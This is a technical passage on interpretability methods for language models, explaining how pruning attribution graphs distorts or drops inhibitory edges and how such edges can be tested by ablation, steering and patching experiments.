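An 80% threshold keeps the excitatory source and about 58 of the inhibitors. The kept edges sum to 5.2, more than five times the true value. Other pruning rules distort the sum further.

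| Rule | Inhibitors kept | Sum of the remaining edges |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 100 | 1.0 |
| Nodes with 80% of the influence | About 58 | 5.2 |
| Edges with an absolute weight above 0.2 | 0 | 11.0 |
| Positive edges only | 0 | 11.0 |

The third rule comes from *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which drops every edge whose absolute weight is below a small cutoff. The value of 0.2 is invented. A cutoff on direct weights can keep a strong inhibitor of a feature that has little influence on the output, but it can also remove any number of small inhibitors, however large their combined effect.

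Pruning skews the result toward whichever sign has the few large inputs, and doesn't favor excitation as such. With one input of −11 and a hundred of +0.12, the same procedure would make the output look more inhibited than it is.

The hundred inhibitors also have identical scores, so which 58 survive depends on how the software sorts ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found that ties can affect published conclusions. They compared circuits from versions of a small model trained to predict the next step of a proof. The circuits appeared to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random. Their circuits came from ablation instead of attribution, but any ranking with a cutoff can have this problem.

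Some methods look for features that a ranking undervalues. For example, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ranks CLT features by the size of their attribution, then reconsiders those just below the cutoff. It pairs each of these with eight features above the cutoff and measures how much the effect of both features together differs from the sum of their separate effects. A feature moves up the ranking if it matters mainly in combination with others.

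This method wouldn't keep the hundred small inhibitors from being pruned if the measure were the output node's value, because the effect of each pair is exactly the sum of its members' effects. It could help where a combination pushes a feature across its threshold.

### How much cancellation to expect

Without published counts of negative edges, it's unclear how often real attribution graphs resemble this example. There is better data on the components a model already has.

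*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divides the logit of a predicted token into contributions from individual MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token had a median total of seven times the net contribution. One prediction appears to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when measured against the absolute total, but only on dozens when measured against the net.

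The count is small partly because the negative contributions reduce the net. If the positive contributions total 8 and the negative ones total −7, the net is 1. Reaching 90% of that net takes only about a ninth of the positive total, which a few large components can supply.

Oskin argues that the opposing contributions are a side effect of how the model carries and organizes information, not a rival circuit. In the main model, keeping an average of eight components at a position and zeroing all the other neurons and attention channels there still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did, in 115 predictions. The chosen components are therefore sufficient when both the other support and the opposition are removed. In the intact model, the opposition could still affect how confident the model is or which of two close answers it gives.

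Attribution graphs probably have less cancellation than this, because few transcoder features are active at once and, without biases, an active feature's positive inputs must outweigh its negative ones. But heavy cancellation is possible at the logits, where the total can have either sign.

### Opposing paths that look important

Ignoring signs can also make a node look more important than it is. Suppose a source S adds 6 to a logit and also activates an inhibitor J, which has no other input and subtracts 6. A third node, K, adds 4, so the logit is 4.

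| Node | Influence | Logit if the node is removed |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.75 | 4 |
| J | 0.375 | 10 |
| K | 0.25 | 0 |

An 80% threshold keeps S, which has the highest influence, and removes K, which has the lowest. But removing S doesn't change the logit, because J becomes inactive at the same time, while removing K would make the logit zero.

A researcher might still want to know about S, because its two effects may cancel on this prompt but not on others, and because J's inhibition is a real part of the computation. But the influence score does not measure how much S supports the answer. On average, the score is still a reasonable guide to what matters, since Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicts the effects of ablation better than direct edge weights do.

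*Perturbation Probing* (2026) shows how opposing effects can spoil a ranking. It looks for MLP neurons that influence whether a model refuses a request. When it ranked neurons by how much their activation changed after the input was perturbed, regardless of direction, ablating the top 50 had less effect than ablating the top 10, because some of the additional neurons pushed the other way and ablating them partly canceled the effect of ablating the others.

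When neurons were ranked by their change multiplied by their signed effect on refusal, ablating more of them consistently had a larger effect. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping signs, because the first ranking also left out how strongly each neuron affects refusal. A fairer baseline would rank neurons by the absolute value of the same product.

### Keeping signs along paths

The information needed for a signed score is already in the graph. Let $C_s$ be the signed contribution of node $s$ to a logit $k$ through all paths. It equals the direct edge plus a share of the contribution of every feature $t$ that $s$ feeds into:

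$$C_s = A_{s\to k} + \sum_t A_{s\to t}\, \frac{C_t}{a_t}$$

Dividing by the activation $a_t$ gives the feature's contribution per unit of activation. In the first example, T contributes 5 to the logit with an activation of 6, so Q contributes −2 × 5/6, or about −1.7. This matches the effect of removing Q. In the example with two opposing paths, S contributes 6 − 6 = 0 and K contributes 4.

The signed score correctly predicts the effect of removing a node only while the features between that node and the logit stay active. For E in the first example, it gives 11.7, although removing E lowers the logit by only 10. Without E, T's pre-activation would be −2, but its activation can't fall below zero.

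Pruning by a signed score also has a weakness, because it would discard S and with it the reason J is active. One solution is to prune by the absolute score, then label each remaining node with its signed contribution. A reader could then see that S has strong effects in both directions and that they cancel out. This would take little extra computation, since it uses the same edge weights.

Few published methods for pruning these graphs seem to keep signs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines influence as a signed quantity but attributes the calculation to Ameisen and colleagues, whose score is unsigned. It ranks features by the absolute value of their influence and, by default, keeps the top features that account for 95% of the total. If the score were signed, this ranking would still keep strong inhibitors.

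*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing a model's knowledge, comes closer. It sums the products of one-step attributions along all paths, and this formula allows negative attributions. If the attributions keep their signs, the total is signed too. But SCAN then accumulates scores from the highest down until it reaches a threshold. If the ranking is also signed, inhibitors rank last and are pruned first. A signed method therefore has to rank by absolute value, but only after summing the paths.

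### Competing answers that have no node

An inhibitor can also receive a low influence score because it strongly suppresses a competing answer. The score weights each logit by its token's probability, so lowering that answer's probability reduces the influence credited to suppressing it.

Suppose a model gives "basketball" a probability of 65% and "football" 2%, and one feature supplies 30% of the absolute input to the "football" logit. If the feature affects nothing else, its influence is 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. If it instead supplied 30% of the absolute input to the "basketball" logit, its influence would be 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195.

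A competing answer with a low probability may have no logit node. With the default 95% cutoff in Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer, the graph has only one logit node when the model gives its answer a probability of 96%. Features then gain no influence from suppressing other answers, however strongly they do so. Similarly, an inactive feature has no influence to pass on to the features that inhibit it.

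Researchers can avoid this by choosing the target themselves. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song give a single logit a weight of 1 instead of weighting several by probability. The target is the old answer in the graph before the factual edit and the new answer in the graph after it. The same method would work for a suppressed competitor. With "football" as the only target, the feature in the example has an influence of 0.3, fifty times the earlier figure.

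The resulting graph contains both what promotes "football" and what inhibits it, because the score is still unsigned. The signs of the edges distinguish the two.

Another option is to trace back from the difference between two logits, as described earlier. A feature's edge into "basketball minus football" is its edge into the "basketball" logit minus its edge into the "football" logit. If a feature lowers "football" by 1 and leaves "basketball" alone, its edge is +1, so the inhibition counts in full regardless of how unlikely "football" is. A feature that raises both by 3 has an edge of zero, so the subtraction removes much of the general support for naming any sport.

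Both approaches require the researcher to name the competitor. Including more logit nodes is less specific, but it doesn't help much if influence still depends on their probabilities.

### How much the threshold matters

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for an acronym prompt at four thresholds and calculated a completeness score for each version, counting pruned nodes as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
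|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 95% to 80% removes more than three quarters of the nodes, while completeness falls by only 0.17. The smaller graph works well for someone who wants to see the main mechanism, but it is less useful for finding inhibitors, because a feature that ranks 100th is kept at 90% and removed at 80%.

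Completeness also ignores sign, so it doesn't show whether pruning has changed the balance between a node's excitatory and inhibitory inputs. In the example with a hundred inhibitors, the pruned graph keeps 80% of the absolute input, but the sum of the remaining inputs is five times the sum before pruning.

Edge thresholds also vary between studies. Harrasse and colleagues kept 95% of edge influence, and the example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper does the same, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept 98%. The 95% threshold is stricter and removes small edges first, so if a weak negative edge is missing from one paper's graph, that is poor evidence that it would be missing from another's.

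On long prompts, graphs omit some edges even before pruning. Hanna and Ameisen computed incoming edges for at most the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs take too much memory. If a model's CLT had 235 active features per token, as the largest one for Haiku does, a prompt of more than about 32 tokens would exceed this limit. A feature beyond the limit has no incoming edges, so its inhibitors' effects on it don't count toward their influence.

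The software also has to estimate which features are most influential before the graph is complete. An inhibitor that acts several steps before the output may look unimportant until the software has worked back to the feature it inhibits.

Pruning added an error of about 4 percentage points to the sums in Mazur and colleagues' graphs, but they pruned mildly, reducing the number of nodes by a factor of only 2.4 and keeping every error node. Ameisen and colleagues remove a much larger share of edges, so their sums may be much further off. An average error also doesn't show which features lost most of their inhibition.

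### Edges that survive many settings

Because pruning thresholds are arbitrary, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same graph with several node and edge thresholds and records how often each edge survives. Edges that survive every time form the core of the circuit. Other edges that survive at least half the time are "contingent". It labels the rest "noise" that a researcher should reject.

If each setting were stricter than the last on both thresholds, the edges that survived all of them would just be those that survived the strictest. Parekh therefore combines strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds in some settings and does the reverse in others. For example, one setting keeps 60% of node influence and 99% of edge influence, and another keeps 90% and 95%.

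A graph depends heavily on these choices. In Gemma-2 (2B), two settings shared on average about a third of the edges that either one kept. In a separate analysis with three settings, 2.5% of the edges survived all three, and 73% survived only one.

The core edges seem to matter. Parekh took activations from a prompt with a different answer and inserted them at the core nodes, then measured how far the output moved toward that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence.

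An edge's failure to survive every pruning setting doesn't justify rejecting it, especially if it is inhibitory. Every setting uses the same unsigned score, so selecting edges that survive across settings mostly favors large ones. Across 25 settings, the edges that survived every time had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only once. The correlation between an edge's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29.

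In the example with a hundred inhibitors, many of the edges could count as noise even though together they subtract 10. In the example with Q, no node threshold of 90% or below would keep the inhibitor, so its stability would be zero across most plausible settings. An edge that survives many settings is probably not an artifact of the threshold, but a strong inhibitory effect may include edges that don't survive.

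### Protecting inhibitors from pruning

If a researcher already suspects a particular inhibitor, the easiest solution is to pin it. Circuit-tracer's visual interface shows pinned nodes and their edges in a separate panel. But the software prunes the graph before creating the files for the interface, whose filter can only make the graph smaller. Someone looking for weak inhibitors should therefore create the files with high thresholds and pin the relevant nodes before filtering the rest.

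Another approach uses attribution only for a first, lenient selection. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) studies how a model completes sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to", where the answer is "Ryan". The known mechanism includes "S-inhibition" heads, which keep later heads from attending to the repeated name. These heads can have low attribution scores, so a strict cutoff risks removing them.

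The method therefore removes only the edges with low scores, then trains a mask that selects a sparse set of the remaining edges while keeping the output close to the original model's. The mask can keep a group of weak inhibitors if removing them together would change the output. But training it takes a set of similar prompts, 200 in this case, whereas an attribution graph needs only one. The nodes are also whole components such as attention heads, so it is unclear how well the method would work with millions of features.

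A simpler change would be to keep a record of what pruning removes. While building a graph, Mazur and colleagues combine the edges from unexpanded features into "truncation-error" nodes, which preserves nearly all of each target's sum. Pruning could combine the edges it removes in the same way, with separate totals for the positive and negative ones. In the example with a hundred inhibitors, the graph would show the 58 that survived and a single edge of −4.2 for the rest, and the inputs would again sum to 1.

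## Testing an inhibitory edge by intervention

If an edge is negative, removing its source should increase the target's activation, which a researcher can test by experiment. In the earlier worked example, an inhibitor with an activation of 4 contributes −1.6 to a feature that fires at 2.3, so without the inhibitor the feature should fire at 3.9.

An inhibitory edge describes the local replacement model, so researchers test it by intervening in the original model. If the target rises when they remove the source, the strength of the evidence depends on how they remove it and which parts of the model they allow to respond.

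### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

CLT features are not part of the original model, so a researcher ablates one by multiplying its activation by its decoder vectors and subtracting the results from the MLP outputs. Doing this layer by layer while the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose an inhibitor contributes −0.5 to a target through layer 2 and −0.3 through layer 3, and the layer 3 part arises only because that layer's MLP responds to what layer 2 wrote. Removing the layer 2 part then also removes the layer 3 part. If the researcher also subtracts the layer 3 decoder, the −0.3 is removed twice, and the target rises by 1.1 instead of 0.8.

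Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the normal run over a chosen range of layers, change the feature's contribution to each one, and hold them at the new values while the later layers run. The MLPs inside the range can't react to the change, so each decoder counts once.

But the change can't spread through the MLPs inside the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a target at layer 3 may receive less inhibition, but the MLP outputs at layers 3 to 5 stay at their preset values, so the target's increased activity can have little or no effect on the output. A researcher who extends the range past the target could wrongly conclude that the inhibition doesn't matter.

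Ameisen and colleagues chose the end of the range separately for each group of features, taking whichever gave the largest effect on the logit. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group can affect the logit, but it makes a positive result more likely and the measured effect larger.

Ameisen and colleagues' alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the CLT features inside the range one layer at a time, so each layer's features can respond to changes in earlier layers. This includes the indirect effects, at least as the replacement model represents them. But errors build up with each round of encoding and decoding, and a change in the target may come from a path other than the edge being tested. They prefer constrained patching for checking a particular edge.

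### Why the direct effect is almost certain to appear

Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention patterns at their original values during interventions. They point out that direct effects are then "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the route from the source's decoders to the target's encoder is the same fixed linear map that the software used to compute the edge. They consider the result guaranteed if the range ends at the target's own layer, although normalization denominators that respond to the change could still alter the size of the effect.

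A rise in the target's activation from 2.3 to 3.9 is therefore weak evidence about the original model. The transcoder computes this activation from the residual stream, so subtracting a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is negative has to raise it. The original model's MLP may or may not respond by writing more of what the target's decoder would write.

Suppose feature A inhibits B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. Ablating A raises B almost automatically, so the informative test is whether C and the token's logit rise too. The same applies if B starts out inactive, since its crossing the threshold follows from arithmetic alone. If B is a "can't answer" feature, for example, a refusal after ablating A would be evidence that suppressing B had affected the output.

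### Ablation and negative steering

Researchers often set a source to a negative multiple of its activation instead of zero. In the worked example, a multiple of −1 has twice the effect on the target that setting the source to zero does.

| Inhibitor's activation | Its input to the target | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | −1.6 | 2.3 |
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 3.9 |
| −4 (steering at −1) | +1.6 | 5.5 |

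Removing the inhibition accounts for half of the total rise of 3.2. The other half is excitation that the source never normally provides. If a later feature fires only when the target reaches 5, steering will activate that feature and ablation won't, even though the inhibitor doesn't normally suppress it.

Negative steering is still useful because a graph may contain only some of the features responsible for an effect, with the rest in error nodes or lost to pruning. If two inhibitors each subtract 1.6 and the researcher has found only one, steering that one to −1 times its value raises the target by 3.2, as removing both would. But the researcher can't tell from the experiment how much inhibition is missing, and so which multiple to use. Making the multiple more negative until the output changes may push the model far beyond anything it does without intervention.

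In the acronym example, steering the "say _A" group at −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, but steering it at −5 had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the weak response partly to the group having only one feature, compared with six in the "say D_" group.

Measuring the response at several intervention strengths is more informative than measuring it at one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did this with neurons that carry a model's answer to whether a statement is true. They varied each neuron between its value on a statement and its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. Within that range, the effects of later components changed almost linearly. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the effects at two others, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond that range, the response leveled off.

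The far end of the range is an activation the model produces on the matching statement, unlike the value obtained by multiplying a feature by −1. A transcoder feature naturally ranges from zero to its highest activation on ordinary text, so ablation, which sets the feature to zero, stays within that range.

### An inhibitory step tested with borrowed activations

Another way to avoid impossible activations is to copy them from a different run. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did this to study how Gemma3-27B detects that researchers have added a vector for some concept, such as bread, to its residual stream. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, the model normally answers "No", and features that the paper calls gates support this answer. The paper proposes a double inhibition in which the injection activates "evidence carrier" features, which suppress the gates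 and so make "Yes" more likely.

The researchers ablated the evidence carriers by resetting them to their values from a run without an injection. For six concepts, this roughly doubled the activation of the main gate feature, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting control features with weak connections to the gate left the gate's activation near its original level.

Negative edges would produce this rise, but the choice of features also favored it, because the researchers identified evidence carriers partly by how much ablating them raised the gate. The tests of the next step are more independent. Resetting the top gate features to their no-injection values, at which they are typically more active, cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting them to their suppressed values on prompts without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials.

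Resetting only the top-ranked evidence carriers reduced detection modestly. The paper reports hundreds of thousands of carriers, each with a small effect. Testing them one at a time could suggest that none matters, so inhibition this diffuse has to be tested by intervening on groups of carriers. The study used per-layer transcoders and an artificial injection, so it supports the general approach but does not validate edges in CLT graphs.

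### How well graphs predict interventions

Case studies test edges that researchers found interesting. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts, ablated every feature in each graph, and recorded the activations of later features. They used constrained patching over three layers, starting at the ablated feature's own layer. They divided each change in activation by the later feature's original activation and compared the result with the influence score between the two features.

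The Spearman correlation between influence and ablation effect was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Few pairs of features had high influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse, so influence is a fairly good guide to which features affect which.

Ameisen and colleagues compared influence, which is unsigned, with the absolute value of each ablation effect, so their comparison doesn't test whether the signs are right. If removing an inhibitor lowered its target by 40% instead of raising it by 40%, the pair would count the same. They also divided each effect by the target's original activation, which excludes targets that started at zero, including any features that the ablation released from complete suppression.

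Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test on FLUX.1. In each of 86 graphs, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time in the original image generator and measured the change in the pre-activations of the other 29. The mean correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, so the mean is a poor guide to any particular graph. These figures also use absolute values.

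Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole against the original model. They made the same change to both models, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting shifts in the residual streams. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The match got much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the shifts. They suspect the frozen normalization denominators are the cause.

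A cosine similarity of 0.8 means an angle of about 37 degrees. If a target read a random direction in the residual stream, it would rise in one model and fall in the other roughly 20% of the time (37/180). This should happen less often for targets with strong edges, because they read directions along which the shift is large. Even the predicted sign is less reliable for a weak negative edge or an effect many layers later.

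### Whether the signs are right

An unsigned score can hide inhibition. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) draws edges between features that fire together, so every edge is positive. Yet removing the sources of edges into one heavily connected feature raised that feature's activation by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in a fine-tuned version, which shows that the sources had been suppressing it.

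No study of CLT graphs seems to have measured how often an edge's sign predicts the sign of an intervention's effect. The closest test is in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, which used graphs built from sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers took the 40 cross-layer edges with the highest weights in each graph. For each edge, they added a small vector in the source's decoder direction throughout a conversation turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. Across 36,000 such interventions, the sign of the change matched the edge's sign almost 100% of the time on average, and at least 95% in every graph.

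That is an excellent result for strong edges, but the paper gives no separate figure for negative ones. If only two of a graph's 40 edges were negative and both had the wrong sign, the graph would still score 95%. The test is also lenient. These edges estimate the effect of a small change, and the experiment added a fixed-size perturbation along the source's direction instead of removing the source's contribution. It also measured only the target's pre-activation, so it did not test whether the target fires.

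A stricter study would sample weak and strong edges of both signs from CLT graphs, set each edge's source to zero, and report the results for negative edges separately. It would also have to distinguish direct effects from total effects, since the two can have opposite signs.

### When other features respond

The predicted rise can also fail to appear because the rest of the model compensates. Suppose the inhibitor in the worked example also suppresses a second inhibitor, whose pre-activation is 0.6, below its threshold of 1. Ablating the original inhibitor raises this pre-activation to 1.5, so the second inhibitor starts to fire and subtracts 1.2 from the target. The target ends up at 2.7 instead of 3.9, which makes the edge of −1.6 look like an edge of only −0.4.

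A default graph does not show this problem, because the second inhibitor was inactive. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such features could dampen the effects of an ablation. Comparing two experiments can reveal the problem. Constrained patching up to the target's layer prevents the second inhibitor from acting and gives 3.9, whereas letting the intermediate layers respond gives 2.7.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures how often features switch on or off after an ablation. In five pairs of autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per token, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the features that switched accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In a pair with no fixed number, they accounted for 5%.

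CLTs have no fixed number of active features either, but a JumpReLU feature jumps from zero to its threshold when it switches on. The share for CLTs could therefore be higher than 5% if the thresholds are high.

To fix this, Li adds the predicted change to every feature's pre-activation, including those of inactive features, and then recomputes which features fire. On the main pair of autoencoders, this cut the median error in predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But the corrected activations gave worse predictions of how the model's preference between two verb forms would change. Their mean error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

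The correction failed because the autoencoder's reconstruction error also changed, canceling much of what the switching features added. A feature that switches on after an ablation may therefore be partly a side effect of how the autoencoder represents the model. It should count as compensation only if it also affects the output.

Some compensation is real. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that supply the correct name in sentences about two people, and backup heads that can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the main heads raised the backups' contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and that the correct name's lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

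Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like self-repair needs no new activity, because some components already counteract the signal before anyone removes it. Of the 68 later components that responded reliably to the verdict neurons, 52 counteracted them, and did so less as the signal weakened. The same thing happens in the earlier example, where removing S left the logit unchanged.

This kind of compensation appears in an attribution graph if the opposing feature is active and its connections don't depend on attention patterns. A researcher can then predict it by adding up the signed paths. Detecting compensation by features that are initially inactive requires an experiment.

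### Running the test again with attention free

Constrained patching with frozen attention tests whether the graph correctly represents the effects it includes, while letting attention patterns change tests the source's effect in the model as a whole. The two results can differ completely, as they did for Haiku's "new sentence" features.

Birardi and Paulo (2025) did not freeze attention when they tested groups of CLT features in Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They suppressed the features for one US state, its capital and a city in it, or some subset of these, and amplified the corresponding features for another state. The model switched to the other state's capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% when they changed random features from the same layers.

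They consider this stronger evidence than a frozen test, in which some effects appear by construction. The results are good evidence that the groups matter, but the default amplification factor was 20, and they searched for a better one when that failed. Each swap also suppressed some features and amplified others, so the results don't show whether any negative edge had the right sign.

For a single inhibitory edge, it is useful to ablate the source both with attention frozen and with attention free. If the target rises in the frozen run but falls in the free run, the negative edge could still be correct, because the source may subtract from the target directly while also directing attention to a position that supplies the target with positive input. If the target rises in both runs, and the output changes as the graph predicts, the source probably inhibits the target in the original model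 on that prompt.
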